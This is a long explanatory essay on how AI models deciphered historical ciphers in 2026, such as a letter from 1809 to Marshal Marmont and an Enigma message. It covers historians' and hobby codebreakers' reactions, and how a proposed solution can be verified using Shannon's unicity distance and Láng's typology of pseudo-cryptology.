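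Selman was "excited" by the result. She had feared that the letter's secret might be trivial, but Perwich was passing on court gossip, including a story that Louis XIV had told his brother not to stop Madame, the brother's wife, from going to England. Her journey was part of the negotiations for a secret treaty between Louis and Charles II. Selman found no sign in the letter that Perwich knew the terms. Historians can therefore see how much of the negotiations an English agent in Paris had and hadn't heard about.

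Before the new models appeared, Michelle Waldispühl, the linguist from the DECRYPT project, used AI to help decipher a letter from the Holy Roman Emperor Maximilian II. According to the University of Oslo, the AI's reading left parts unclear, so she checked it by hand for errors. The letter was campaign propaganda from Maximilian's attempt to become king of Poland-Lithuania in the 1570s. He promised rewards to his supporters and threatened others with military force.

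Historians enjoyed such moments before 2026. When Camille Desenclos and her colleagues presented the letter from Charles V in 2022, she said historians rarely get to read something that no one had been able to read for five centuries, according to Live Science's *Emperor king's top secret assassination letter finally decrypted after 500 years*. Her pleasure came from the letter, which the team had spent six months working on.

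Neglect explains why the Marmont letter went unsolved better than it explains the Enigma message MVUEH, which experienced codebreakers had already given plenty of attention. For MVUEH, the model contributed something other than attention.

A neglected document may also turn out to be unimportant. Most of what Eugène told Marmont was already in Napoleon's correspondence, so historians who had ignored the letter had not missed much. But nobody could be sure of that without reading it. If a model can decipher a letter in an afternoon, historians can check documents that they have only a weak reason to think valuable and that would not justify six months of work.

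### Newcomers in a specialist field

AFP described codebreaking as the work of scholars and dedicated hobbyists until AI made it accessible to other people. AFP's main example of a newcomer was Church, who had needed to learn "very little". He felt "an unbelievable sense of satisfaction and excitement" when he saw the plaintext, much the same reward that had kept hobbyists working on their puzzles for years.

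Antal and colleagues had hoped that AI would help such newcomers solve easy postcards, but Church started with a letter of 1,300 signs.

The newcomers Church, Leffen and Jaff knew little about ciphers but, unlike most people, knew a good deal about getting results from AI. It is less clear how a local historian with a coded family letter would do, particularly if the letter were not on any list and nobody had published part of its key.

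Church also relied on people already in the field, especially Tant for the partial key and Tomokiyo for the list and the checking. Tomokiyo told AFP that he was excited to see old problems solved but also had regrets.

### Admiration for the model's work

Weierud knew from long experience how difficult MVUEH was. In the account Schneier quoted on his blog, Weierud wrote that "the most astonishing thing about this break" was that Astra had done it entirely on its own. The model had written a software version of the Bombe, the machine that wartime codebreakers used to search for Enigma settings.

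Weierud and his colleagues were still going through Astra's logs and "discovering amazing details", such as the references to archive files. In a comment under Schneier's post, Weierud wrote that it was interesting how far the model had gone to get information from primary sources. He wondered whether it had registered as a researcher with the German federal archives, but was not sure the archives let chatbots in.

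Schneier introduced Weierud's account with "This is pretty amazing". Two weeks earlier, he had been less enthusiastic about Urquhart's ciphers, which had turned out to be much simpler.

Some of Schneier's readers were impressed by both. One, signing as Rontea, commented under Schneier's earlier post and praised Fable for choosing a promising target, finding a pattern that people had overlooked and checking it against the history. Another reader, Clive Robinson, considered such successes real but narrow. He thought AI does well where there are very many possibilities and simple rules for checking each one. He argued that such tools would take over the drudgery in mathematics and leave people more time for creative work.

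Robinson's description fits Enigma closely but the Urquhart solution less well, because little was left to search once Fable had connected the numbers with the book.

### The historian behind the "Rosetta Stone"

On 2 October Live Science reported that historians were excited about AI's potential to become a modern "Rosetta Stone" for coded messages. Linternaute, a French site, attributed the comparison to Michael Rowe, a researcher in European history at King's College London. It said some specialists were enthusiastic but named only Rowe, so Live Science's report may rest largely on his reaction.

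The Rosetta Stone carries the same decree in Greek and in two Egyptian scripts. Scholars could read only the Greek, and they deciphered hieroglyphs partly by comparing the versions. Live Science opens by describing AI as a new Rosetta Stone that will translate old messages. Rowe seems to have meant something more modest, because he goes on, in Linternaute's translation, to mention testing AI on a letter whose contents are already known.

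زكير (2026), in *«حجر رشيد» جديد.. ماذا كشف الذكاء الاصطناعي في رسالة نابليون؟*, an article for the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, explains the phrase in the same way. The letter is a "Rosetta Stone" because historians can compare it with Napoleon's other correspondence to judge how well the AI read it.

If so, Rowe was welcoming a good test. Megyesi's group in Stockholm had picked the Borg cipher for a similar reason. The Marmont letter is a better test in one respect, because nobody had published a plaintext that Astra could have copied. But it is a worse test in another, because historians knew only roughly what Eugène had to tell Marmont, so they can check the armies and numbers more easily than the exact wording.

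The comparison is also limited because scholars could apply what they learned from the stone to hieroglyphs in general, whereas the key to the Marmont letter will only decrypt other messages in the same cipher. Still, a successful test can make historians more willing to try a model on a letter whose contents nobody knows. Linternaute looked forward to seeing AI tried on private coded correspondence, poorly understood writing systems and illegible texts, but added that an AI decipherment is not historical proof.

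Historians' interest in AI went well beyond one letter. On 15 and 16 October, as AFP's story came out, Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore hosted the American Historical Association's *AI and History Conference 2026*. The room was full, with a waiting list. The organisers wanted to know what AI can do for historians and what the profession would have to change to use it rigorously. The full room is a sign of interest rather than approval, because they had invited people still evaluating the technology as well as those already using it.

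### Breen's case for working with AI companies

Benjamin Breen, a historian who writes the newsletter Res Obscura, made the most detailed argument in favour. Breen (2026) wrote in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* that groups of historians working with the best current models would produce "numerous advances in historical knowledge". He thought this had not been true even a year earlier. He wanted AI companies, historians and funding agencies to start setting up such collaborations.

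Breen did not expect models to help with every historical question. He borrowed a word that the models themselves like to use, "tractable", and gave five tests for whether a problem deserves it:

1. Experts have already identified a group of problems that need solving.
2. The necessary data are fully digitised and accessible.
3. The problems suit what the models are unusually good at, such as reasoning in several languages, advanced mathematics or long independent searches through large collections.
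4. Custom-written software could help to solve them.
5. Someone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution.

Breen considers the last test the most important and thinks it is a key part of why models have advanced so fast in mathematics but not in the humanities. Mathematicians can agree that a proof is correct, but historians with the same documents may still disagree about why Austria went to war in 1809.

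The Marmont letter passes all five tests, including the last, since anyone can run Church's script to regenerate the plaintext and see whether it makes sense. Most ciphers on hobbyists' lists would probably do nearly as well, which helps explain why the new models affected codebreaking before most other historical work.

Breen named three kinds of problem that meet his conditions. The first is codebreaking, where he pointed to the two German messages that Astra had read and to Daniel Bourdeau's work. The second is tracing a text through its translations and adaptations. The third is connecting discoveries that specialists in separate fields have published without noticing each other's work, and Breen thought this might matter most.

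Breen's example of such a connection was MVUEH. He argued that the breakthrough came from noticing all the available information, and he quoted Weierud's remark that Astra appeared to have found a note about the new archive collections. But two days before Breen's article appeared, Weierud had written under Schneier's post that the archive files were probably not important to the break, which weakens the example. Breen's general point still holds, because the break did depend on Astra's guess about the neighbouring message.

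Breen had tried two problems of his own. One involved Isaac Newton, who spent years on alchemy and once freely translated a passage from a French alchemical text into Latin. Breen used Astra to identify the passage, and as far as he could tell, nobody had done so before. Other historians can check the match by comparing the French with the Latin. Confirming that the discovery is new is harder, since someone may have mentioned it in a footnote long ago.

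The other trial concerned *Liber Loagaeth*, a book that Edward Kelley dictated to John Dee, an adviser and occultist in Elizabethan England. Kelley claimed to receive the text from angels, and Dee believed it was in their language. Breen asked Astra to work out what the book was, and it concluded that the book contained no code and was almost entirely nonsense syllables. Astra also measured how often the characters repeat and compared the results with Dee's diary. It reported that Kelley became lazier and repeated himself more after a certain date.

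Breen found the verdict convincing because he already thought Kelley was a charlatan. But the trial does badly on his own fifth test. A finding that a book has no meaning gives other people nothing to read, unlike a recovered prayer for King Charles. Someone might still find a meaning that Astra missed. The comparison with the diary is easier to check, since anyone can count the repetitions again.

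Breen said these were early results and that his forecast of many advances was a guess. He was also a little uneasy about the models, which he described as "maniacally determined" once they judge a problem solvable. He noted that experts often struggle to trace how they search. Church had praised AI for the same persistence.

### AI for archives that are not in cipher

AFP's story also covered three projects that use AI to read other old documents. Their leaders were enthusiastic about AI, but they were talking about transcription and imaging rather than codebreaking. These texts are not encrypted, but modern readers cannot read them because there are too many pages, the handwriting is difficult or the page is inside a lump of charcoal.

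Daniel Stoekl Ben Ezra, of the École Pratique des Hautes Études in Paris, leads a project to transcribe 10 million pages of Hebrew manuscripts. "No human being could process such a quantity," he told AFP. His team wants to build a searchable collection on Jewish history and culture, which he compared to a "huge Facebook of the past". Researchers could use it to find links between people, places and ideas in manuscripts nobody has read together.

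The historian Julie Claustre leads e-NDP, which has trained an AI system to transcribe 14,600 Latin pages from the medieval archives of Notre Dame in Paris. She estimated that transcribing them by hand would take several decades. If that means 30 years, the pace is about two pages per working day. At that rate, one person would need some 20,000 years to transcribe the Hebrew manuscripts.

AFP called the work at Notre Dame "not dissimilar to code-breaking". The two are somewhat alike, because the notaries who kept the minutes abbreviated heavily and used technical terms. But they were writing for colleagues who knew the same abbreviations, and a modern reader can learn them. The work at Notre Dame is nearly all transcription, which is half the work on a historical cipher.

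Claustre's team has already used the transcriptions to learn about the cathedral's daily life, staff, building work and care of abandoned children. She told AFP that the system was "not just a time-saver", because it let historians pursue questions that had been out of reach. A historian studying how the cathedral treated abandoned children would once have had to read thousands of pages to find the few that mention them.

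The system recognises between 88% and 94% of characters correctly, so a line of 50 characters would contain between three and six mistakes on average. The errors affect a larger share of words than of characters. If each letter is equally likely to be right, independently of the others, the system would read about 53% of five-letter words without a mistake at the lower rate (0.88⁵) and about 73% at the higher one (0.94⁵).

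In practice mistakes tend to cluster, for example where the ink has faded or a notary was in a hurry. More words would then be entirely correct than the calculation suggests, but the difficult passages would contain more errors.

Such mistakes matter more in searches for people who rarely appear in the records. An abandoned child may appear only once, and if the software has misread a letter of the name, a search will miss that entry unless it also accepts near matches. A canon who appears in 200 entries will still turn up even if the search misses a third of them. AFP does not report how the project finds and corrects its errors.

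Another historian, Jesús Sanjurjo, found that omissions were a bigger problem than wrong letters. For a year he used an AI model almost every working day to read 19th-century records from the royal prison in Havana. In *The Machine's Silences*, Sanjurjo (2026) wrote that the model was fast and mostly accurate but sometimes left things out without warning, such as a note in the margin, a second offence or the short line recording that a prisoner had died. He argued that anyone who checks a transcription against the page will notice an invented detail, but won't notice a missing one unless they look for it. One skipped line would also barely change a page's accuracy score.

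Sanjurjo studies slavery and abolition, and many of the people he writes about are known only from records that officials kept to control and punish them. He was not enthusiastic about AI at first, which gives both his approval and his warning more weight.

The third project in AFP's story concerns the Herculaneum scrolls, a private library that the eruption of Vesuvius turned to charcoal in 79 AD. The Australian writer Adam Spencer says the villa that housed it may have belonged to Julius Caesar's father-in-law. Many of the scrolls, found in the 1750s, fell apart when people tried to open them. Researchers now X-ray a scroll, use software to follow its layers and flatten them into an image, and use AI to pick out traces of ink.

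Marchant reported in *How AI is unlocking ancient texts* that in October 2023 the papyrologist Federica Nicolardi was emailed an image of a fragment that would permanently change her research. In June 2026 researchers in Italy announced that, for the first time, they had virtually unrolled a complete scroll, a treatise on ethics. The AI makes the ink visible so that scholars can read the text, which is in a language they already know.

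These projects could eventually help codebreakers. Ryabov and Desenclos's team both recovered keys from other letters that had the plaintext in the margin, but such letters are hard to find while archives exist only as handwriting. Once software has transcribed millions of pages, a codebreaker or a model can search them for a name, a date or a repeated phrase. Neither Stoekl Ben Ezra nor Claustre mentioned this use to AFP, but the transcriptions would supply the digitised material that Breen's second test requires.

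## What did codebreakers regret, and how widely is the regret shared?

Satoshi Tomokiyo told AFP that he was excited to see old problems solved but had "mixed feelings", because AI "seems to have solved these difficult problems so easily". A fellow codebreaker had told him, "I feel useless." The Straits Times and other outlets carried both remarks in October 2026, and the headlines about "mixed feelings" are based on them. One named hobbyist and one unnamed colleague are too few to show how codebreakers in general feel.

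Tomokiyo had good reason to be excited, since he collects ciphers he can't read in the hope that someone else can. In October 2025, he posted on Cryptiana his transcription of a letter that Michel Le Tellier, the French war minister, sent to a general in Flanders in 1657. The letter begins in ordinary French and changes to cipher just as Le Tellier is about to explain what the king intends. Tomokiyo thought the passage might be too short to break, but wrote that he would be "eager to know" if anyone managed it.

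A year later, people using AI had solved most of the ciphers on his list in about a month. AFP does not name the ciphers, so it is unclear whether Le Tellier's letter is one of them.

### Pleasure, credit and feeling needed

Codebreakers who regret that AI solved these ciphers might miss the pleasure of solving them, the credit for being first, or the feeling that others need their skill. The remarks AFP published fit some of these losses better than others.

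Tomokiyo's comment about how easily AI solved the problems best fits the loss of pleasure. His blog gives some idea of what he enjoys. Five years after posting the Venetian ambassador's letter of 1552, he matched its signs and remarked that the first step no longer seemed so difficult to think of. Codebreakers often find a cipher easy once they have solved it, but Tomokiyo had to work for that feeling, and someone who gives the problem to a model may not have to.

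Codebreaking is also a social pleasure. On 1 February 2026 Tomokiyo posted a challenge in a running key cipher, whose key is a text as long as the message, such as a passage from a book. He had heard that people could break such ciphers but was "not convinced", and asked for 20 consecutive words as proof. Within a week Matthew Brown sent him far more. He used a computer to search for long words that might fit, then extended the fragments by hand. Tomokiyo congratulated Brown in Cryptiana (2026) and updated his article on the subject.

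AI need not spoil this kind of exchange, because Tomokiyo can set another challenge and Brown can solve it without a model, just as people do crosswords when the answers are printed at the back. An old letter is different because nobody alive knows what is in it. Once someone publishes the plaintext, later codebreakers can still practise on the cipher, but they can't be the first to discover the letter's contents.

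Some people keep a puzzle's solution secret so that others can still try to solve it. In September 2025, the writer Jaret Kobek and the playwright Richard Byrne found the plaintext of the 97-character fourth part of Kryptos, the CIA's sculpture, among the sculptor's papers at the Smithsonian, where he had left it by mistake. They did not plan to publish it. An anonymous bidder then paid $963,000 for the sculptor's archive, including the solution, and Tomokiyo expected the buyer to keep it secret too, as the sculptor wished.

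Nobody would keep the contents of the letter to Marmont secret, because historians want to read it. Deciphering it gives them a new document but leaves hobbyists with one fewer puzzle to solve. Tomokiyo is both a puzzle-solver and a historian of ciphers, which may be why he felt both excitement and regret.

The evidence about credit is less direct. AFP's reporters wrote, in their own words, that technology was "draining the satisfaction of being first to crack a cipher". They may have been summarising something Tomokiyo told them, but the article doesn't quote him or his colleague about being first.

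Codebreakers care about being the first to solve a cipher. The honours roll on the Crypto Cellar site names only the first person to break each Enigma message. But being beaten to a solution was part of the hobby before 2026. When Brown solved William Perwich's letter in 2025, George Lasry had already solved it.

AI has brought in more rivals, including people who started only that month, and made credit harder to assign. The developer who sent in the first solution to the Enigma message MVUEH had used GPT-6 Astra, and Weierud wrote that the model had broken it entirely on its own. Other codebreakers may give someone who solves a message first in this way less credit than they gave Lasry for using software he had written himself.

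The colleague who felt "useless" probably felt no longer needed and doubted that there was any point in trying. AFP put the remark in the same sentence as its comment about being first, but the two feelings are different, because a codebreaker who comes second can still be useful. Brown came second with the Perwich letter, and his solution independently confirmed Lasry's.

The remark is hard to weigh because AFP does not report who made it, what cipher the person had been working on, or whether they meant it seriously. People say such things to friends both in real distress and as a rueful joke.

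The remark was too gloomy if taken literally. Carter Church asked Tomokiyo to check the Marmont letter, and Weierud checked the solution to the Enigma message. Tomokiyo also expects some hard ciphers to remain unsolved for years. Still, people who took up codebreaking to solve ciphers may find little comfort in checking other people's solutions.

### Were the problems really so easy?

Tomokiyo's word "easily" could mean that AI is much better than people at codebreaking, which would give an experienced codebreaker more reason to feel useless. It could also mean that some of the problems had been easier than everyone thought, which would be embarrassing but would cast less doubt on the value of a codebreaker's skill.

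The Urquhart ciphers fit the second explanation, as Jaff recognised, because the key was in the author's book. The Marmont letter is similar. In a comment on *Another Historic Cipher Falls to AI* (Schneier, 2026), a reader signing as KC quoted Church's view that "a patient specialist could have done this in 1970" and concluded that solving the letter had just been a matter of time.

MVUEH is harder to explain away. Pointing the model to the website took little effort, but experienced codebreakers had tried and failed to break the cipher. If Tomokiyo's colleague had worked on ciphers that difficult, the remark is easier to understand.

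### Tomokiyo before the "turning point"

Before the autumn, Tomokiyo had mentioned AI on his blog mostly as something that did not work very well. In November 2025 he wrote that Jim Sanborn, the sculptor of Kryptos, had received tens of thousands of claimed solutions. The number had shot up because people were sending "meaningless" decryptions written by AI, and Sanborn began charging $50 to look at each submission.

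Tomokiyo was relaying press reports there, but in February 2026 he described a failure he had seen himself. He had written an article about a cipher from the Japanese television series *Hard Nuts*. The cipher replaces each letter with its number in the alphabet and uses those numbers as powers of the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on. CAB, for example, has the numbers 3, 1 and 2, so it becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600. The recipient factors 600 into primes and turns the powers back into letters.

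Tomokiyo's example was a 36-digit number that hides the word ENIGMA. Its prime factors are all 13 or smaller, so a simple program can find them almost at once. He added that he found it interesting that AI had "failed in this simple task".

Tomokiyo did not name the model or explain what had gone wrong. It may have failed to recognise the trick or made an arithmetic mistake. His surprise in the autumn makes more sense if the AI he had tried seven months earlier could not decipher a six-letter word, though one failure on a television puzzle doesn't show that he thought AI would never break a serious cipher.

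By October Tomokiyo had written on his website that 2026 "will be remembered as a turning point for codebreaking of historical ciphers". AFP quoted only that sentence, which is neutral in tone, but in his interview he seems to have found the change both welcome and unwelcome.

His blog also shows that much of his hobby does not depend on being first to solve a cipher. Between 26 January and 16 March 2026 he wrote a dozen posts, and only one reported a solution to a cipher on his list. Most of the others were about the history of secret writing. One was about an imperial diplomat in Constantinople who resisted a new cipher in 1646 because switching to it would cause "irreparable confusion and hindrance". The autumn solutions give Tomokiyo more material for articles like these, even if they leave him fewer puzzles.

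### One interview in many newspapers

Several newspapers carried the same AFP story about codebreakers' regret in late October, though a reader could easily have thought that each had found the regret independently. The Malaysian newspaper The Star, which published the same text as The Straits Times, named the reporters as Katie Forster and Zoe Leroy. Digital Journal put the story online less than two hours before The Straits Times did.

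The Irish site TechCentral.ie followed three days later with Kitson (2026), *'Mixed feelings' as AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, which has a different byline but almost exactly the same wording, including every quotation from Tomokiyo. All these versions count as one source. They show how far the story travelled but add no evidence that other codebreakers agreed with him.

AFP also opened its story by calling the use of AI "a trend described as a 'turning point'" without saying who had described it that way. Tomokiyo is named only later. The headline also leaves "mixed feelings" unattributed, which makes one man's words look like the mood of a whole field.

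The Straits Times then added an AI-written summary that went further. In it, "amateur and professional code-breakers" call AI a turning point, and "some" of them have mixed feelings. AFP quoted no professional codebreaker. Only Tomokiyo, a patent engineer who breaks ciphers in his spare time, used the phrase "turning point" or "mixed feelings".

The summary also changed Tomokiyo's statement that AI solved the problems "so easily" to "too easily". His wording expresses surprise and some regret, but the summary's suggests that codebreakers thought the problems should have stayed difficult. Someone who read only the summary would imagine a larger and more resentful group of codebreakers than AFP had found.

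Other outlets focused on the more cheerful part. TechRadar's *'What AI mostly brings is persistence'* took its title from Church's comment to AFP. TechRadar also wrote in a headline that AI was "quietly dunking on humans" as it broke old encryption mysteries. The journalist's joke is close to what Tomokiyo's colleague seems to have felt.

The other people in AFP's story expressed no regret. Church was delighted with his solution, and he had no earlier career as a codebreaker. Daniel Stoekl Ben Ezra and Julie Claustre were pleased with AI that transcribes manuscripts, but it hadn't solved a puzzle they wanted to solve themselves, so their enthusiasm doesn't show how a historian who enjoys breaking ciphers would feel.

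### Other codebreakers' reactions

Klaus Schmeh, who compiled the list of the top 50 unsolved messages, had at least as much reason as Tomokiyo to miss the old puzzles. He had worked for years on five enciphered messages transmitted in February 1944 by Walter Koehler, a German agent sent to the United States during the Second World War. In September 2026 Eren Bozbulut, a 22-year-old Turkish cybersecurity researcher, read all five with the help of GPT-6 Astra and other models, according to Netzwoche's *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (2026).

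Bozbulut had found a message in the US Coast Guard archives that resembled one of the five. Working with the models, he compared the two messages and discovered that the key came from passages in an 1893 Dutch prayer book. A few weeks later, a Russian engineer used AI to read another message, found in a buried bottle in Baltiysk, near Kaliningrad.

Schmeh wrote about both solutions on his blog. The links to his posts describe each as "another top 50 crypto mystery", which sounds more like satisfaction than complaint. But Netzwoche reports only that he described the solutions, not how he felt about someone else finding them.

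Frode Weierud's reaction is better documented. He and his colleagues had failed for years to solve MVUEH, yet he published the news of Astra's success within two days of hearing about it. He seemed to enjoy working out how the model had solved it, much as he might have enjoyed studying another person's solution.

Weierud was announcing a result, though, so he had little reason to discuss any regrets. Someone can admire a solution and still wish they had found it themselves. Codebreakers who have lost interest may also stop posting, and the blogs of those who continue would not reflect that loss of interest.

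Readers of Schneier's blog noticed they were hearing little from specialists. In September, a reader named KC wondered under Schneier's post on the Urquhart ciphers whether "more historical cryptanalysts" would weigh in. After the Marmont solution, another reader, Jammy, asked only, "What happens now?" Neither reader expressed regret or claimed to speak for codebreakers.

Before the autumn solutions, the academic Michelle Waldispühl had already considered the possibility that AI would take over the work. She described deciphering a letter from the Thirty Years' War whose writer used up to eight signs for the letter E. The job went "back and forth between the machine and the human validator", and she needed her knowledge of old German to make progress. "Maybe at some point AI can do it completely independently," she said in an article carried by Hiru News.

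Waldispühl did not sound worried, perhaps because she studies old languages and wants to read the letters, so a faster method helps her. But she was talking about something that had not yet happened, and Weierud, who has no university post to protect, welcomed it after it had. Their reactions therefore don't support a simple division between academics who welcome AI and hobbyists who regret it.

### Regret without a job at stake

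Right after the remark about feeling useless, AFP noted that AI is surpassing people in fields from mathematics to programming and may change or eliminate many jobs. This placement suggests that codebreakers share a fear common among other workers. For Tomokiyo, at least, the comparison does not fit well, because he earns his living as a patent engineer and would keep his income if AI solved every cipher on his list.

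A young mathematician or programmer has more to lose than a hobbyist codebreaker, because a machine that does the same work may affect whether they get hired. Surveys of people in those fields therefore can't replace a survey of codebreakers. Mathematicians may both worry about their careers and miss the pleasure of the work, but a question about job prospects would measure only the worry. A hobbyist could answer that nothing had changed and still have lost what they most enjoyed doing in the evenings.

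The researchers paid to build AI for historical ciphers are in the position closest to the mathematicians'. They had spent years on specialised tools when companies released general-purpose models that anyone could try on the same documents. AFP mentioned this research in half a sentence and quoted no one who does it.

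## How can anyone tell that an AI's solution is right?

The people who wrote these messages are dead, so they cannot confirm a solution. Jaff suspected that for many old ciphers nobody would ever know whether a proposed answer was correct. Language models make checking harder because they can write a convincing imitation of a letter from 1809 without deciphering anything.

Church thought his own solution was safe from this doubt because other people could test it mechanically. He told Live Science that there is "essentially zero chance an incorrect key could produce coherent and historically consistent output". This argument is good when the text is long and the key is strict, but much weaker when the text is short or the solver can choose between several readings of a sign.

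### Why a wrong key usually gives nonsense

A key has to work everywhere in a message. If a codebreaker decides that 47 means C, every 47 becomes a C, including those in words nobody has read yet. A wrong guess may make one word look more plausible, but it will put wrong letters in others.

A wrong substitution table can go unnoticed in a short message because there are few other words for it to garble. The soldier's note NFFU BU OPPO meant MEET AT NOON, but another table turns it into KEEP UP ANNA, with each sign still standing for the same letter throughout. Both versions are sensible English, so the ten letters of ciphertext aren't enough to tell which one the soldier meant.

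In the 1940s the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much text is enough. His "unicity distance" is the length of ciphertext beyond which only one key is likely to fit:

unicity distance = uncertainty of the key (in bits) ÷ redundancy of the language (in bits per letter)

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one table out of the 4 × 10²⁶ possible in simple substitution takes about 88 bits.

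Redundancy measures how predictable a language is. If all 26 letters were equally likely and came in random order, each would carry 4.7 bits of information. In real English a letter carries only about 1.5 bits, because a reader can often guess what comes next. The difference, 3.2 bits, is the redundancy. Each extra letter of ciphertext therefore rules out about eight in nine of the remaining wrong keys.

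For simple substitution in English, the unicity distance is about 88 ÷ 3.2, or 28 letters. With 40 letters, the chance that any wrong key still gives sensible text is roughly one in a trillion. These figures are averages, and they assume the solver has identified the language and cipher type correctly. They measure how far to trust a key that somebody has found, not how hard it is to find one.

A large table of code signs needs far more text than simple substitution does. Suppose a codebook has 1,000 signs for 1,000 words, and the codebreaker knows the words but not which sign stands for each. The uncertainty of the key is about 8,500 bits, nearly a hundred times as much as in simple substitution. A single message is rarely long enough to remove that much uncertainty, and many of the signs will appear in it only once or not at all.

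The letter to Marmont falls between these extremes. Suppose each of its 155 different signs could stand for any of about a thousand letters and words, which is more options than Astra really had. That makes about 10 bits per sign and 1,550 bits for the whole key, so the unicity distance would be about 480 signs. This estimate is rough, because French is not exactly as redundant as English and signs for words behave differently from signs for letters. But the message is 1,300 signs long, which leaves plenty of room for error.

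Church's argument therefore holds for his key as a whole, though not for the five signs that occur only once.

### Fluent text that proves little

In May 2025 the US Association of Former Intelligence Officers (AFIO) announced a winner of its contest to decode a letter dated 20 February 1808. AFIO's *We have a winner in the Armstrong Madison encrypted letter contest* (2025) gave the plaintext, a complaint about French treatment of American ships, and a table matching code numbers to words. The decoded text was in fluent English, and its subject suited the date.

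Five months later, the editor of James Madison's papers was still asking codebreakers for help with this letter. According to Cryptiana's *Decoding Armstrong's Letter* (2025), many of John Armstrong's letters to Madison can be read with a key that researchers reconstructed from deciphered material, but this one uses a different code.

The published case for the winning text is weak, although the editor's appeal does not prove the text wrong. AFIO cited its formal diplomatic tone and its similarities to Armstrong's letters of 1804 and 1806, but anyone who had read those letters could imitate their tone without looking at the numbers. The announcement also calls Armstrong Secretary of War and Madison President, but in February 1808 Armstrong was the American minister in Paris and Madison was Secretary of State.

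This kind of mistake is easy to make when the numbers in a code stand for whole words. If most numbers occur only once, a solver can write a plausible sentence and assign its words to the numbers in order. The resulting table will reproduce the sentence perfectly, but the same method could produce an unrelated sentence just as well.

In *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology*, a paper for the 2025 HistoCrypt conference, Benedek Láng imagines someone who reads a mysterious text as a string of nouns with no grammar. Another solver could turn the same signs into a list of demons or alchemical terms, and neither could prove the other wrong. Láng advises against this approach because it works "too easily".

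Solvers can also go wrong by ignoring most of the text. Láng's example is the "Bible code", which the American journalist Michael Drosnin made famous. Drosnin searched the Hebrew Bible for letters at equal intervals that spelled names, then looked for suggestive words nearby. Every third letter of GENERALIZATION spells NAZI, and a long book contains many such coincidences. When Drosnin challenged his critics to find assassinations in *Moby-Dick*, they found those of Abraham Lincoln, Indira Gandhi and several others.

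### Láng's order of ciphers

Láng, who works at Eötvös Loránd University in Hungary, arranged ciphers by how well other people can confirm a solution. His paper runs roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

| Type of cipher | What confirms a solution | What leaves doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple substitution, and ciphers that switch between several alphabets in a fixed order | The key works on any other part of the text | Very little, apart from odd spelling and writers' mistakes |
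| Homophonic substitution and nomenclators | Shannon's formula for the letters; context for the word signs | Short texts with many signs; word signs that nobody can identify |
| Transposition | The rule accounts for every letter | Solvers who pick out patterns and ignore the rest |
| Book ciphers | The numbers pick out sensible text from a known edition | Different editions, miscounted words or a book nobody has found |
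| Invented languages | Other readers learn the proposed vocabulary and use it on new passages | A loose enough vocabulary fits almost anything |

The second row includes the messages of the Zodiac, a serial killer who sent ciphers to Californian newspapers from 1969. Specialists rejected a solution that a historian of cryptography proposed for the first half of Zodiac 340. Láng explains that a text of about 170 characters with nearly 100 different signs gives a solver too much freedom. By Shannon's formula, a key that assigns one of 26 letters to each of 100 signs needs about 147 characters, so 170 would leave little margin.

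David Oranchak and his colleagues later read all 340 characters. When they presented their solution in late 2020, many other people tested it and got similar results, and the FBI confirmed it. Láng reports that the solution was almost completely confirmed by the following night.

Book ciphers are the fourth of the five. In a book cipher, each number points to a word or letter in a particular book, and Láng considers such ciphers almost impossible to break without the right edition. His main example is the Beale papers, three sets of numbers that supposedly lead to buried gold. In the 1880s, James B. Ward published a clear plaintext for the second set, produced by replacing each number with the first letter of the matching word in the Declaration of Independence.

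When cryptologists repeated Ward's procedure, they got a much messier text. Copies of the Declaration differ slightly, and whoever enciphered the message had miscounted some words. Ward had apparently used the right version and made the same counting mistakes, but mentioned neither problem. Láng suggests that Ward may have written the cipher himself, in which case the plaintext would be correct but the story of the treasure false.

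A solution can eventually convince people even when the text is in an invented language. Two Hungarian researchers, Gábor Tokai and Levente Király, read the Rohonc Codex, a manuscript in an unknown script, as a collection of Bible stories and prayers. They worked out words from some passages and used them to read others, where they found the same numbers as in the Gospels, such as five loaves and two fish. Láng finds their solution persuasive but thinks nobody should expect it to be complete.

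### What Tomokiyo checked in the 1809 letter

The letter to Marmont belongs in Láng's second row. The signs that stand for letters are easy to test, but the readings of the 29 signs that stand for words depend more on context.

Church asked Tomokiyo to verify the solution, but AFP's story in The Straits Times did not report what Tomokiyo checked. He may have compared the signs with the image, run Church's script, or read the French and the key and found them convincing. Comparing the signs with the image would be the strongest check, because the script starts from Astra's transcription. If Astra misread a blurred sign, the script will repeat the mistake.

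The transcription also left room for judgement. Astra reduced its 175 provisional kinds of sign to 155. A solver who merges two signs just to make the French read correctly can make a bad key look better. Church writes that the model decided which marks were variants before it began the codebreaking, which reduces this risk. But it also went back to the image afterwards, so a transcription by someone who hasn't seen the French would be a useful check.

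Tant's partial key supports the solution in two ways. First, his values and the ones Astra found together produce continuous French. If the letter had been in another cipher, his values would have produced wrong letters in every line. Second, the five words that Church gives as examples of words with their own signs (*de*, *que*, *les*, *vous* and *général*) are all among the words listed without signs on the ARCSI page. This match is weaker evidence, because Astra had the table and could have tried those words first.

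The letter's agreement with Napoleon's order is harder to weigh, because we would expect it if the solution were correct, but also if a model that knew the order had invented the letter. Church's second run, without the texts connected with Napoleon and Marmont, only partly addresses the second possibility. According to 凤凰网, he removed them as reference material, but the model would still have whatever it had learned about Napoleon in training.

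Repeated signs are better protection against an invented reading. Each kind of sign occurs more than eight times on average, so making up a sentence in one line would also determine letters in many other lines. A second letter written in the same cipher would be an even better test. If Church's key turned it into sensible French without changes, hardly any doubt would remain.

### The dispute over Urquhart's prayers

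Urquhart's ciphers are book ciphers, but they avoid the worst problem in Láng's fourth row because the key is the book in which they appear. To decipher the Distich, a reader takes the first number in a line, counts that many words into the first of Urquhart's 32 paragraphs and writes down the first letter of that word. The second number applies to the second paragraph, and so on.

Jaff called the result "extremely self-verifying" and pointed out that each line has exactly 32 letters. The length alone is not evidence, because this rule always turns 32 numbers into 32 letters. The evidence for the solution is that the letters form complete English words, the two lines rhyme on "and" and "land", and they make a prayer for the king Urquhart supported.

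The rule also leaves almost nothing to adjust. Even if Fable had tried a million rules of this sort before finding one that worked, choosing among them takes only 20 bits, so about six letters of sensible text would be enough to identify the right one. The Distich has 64 letters. Jaff admits to one doubtful count, where the Latin phrase *hinc inde* has to count as a single word, but one adjustment in 64 does little harm.

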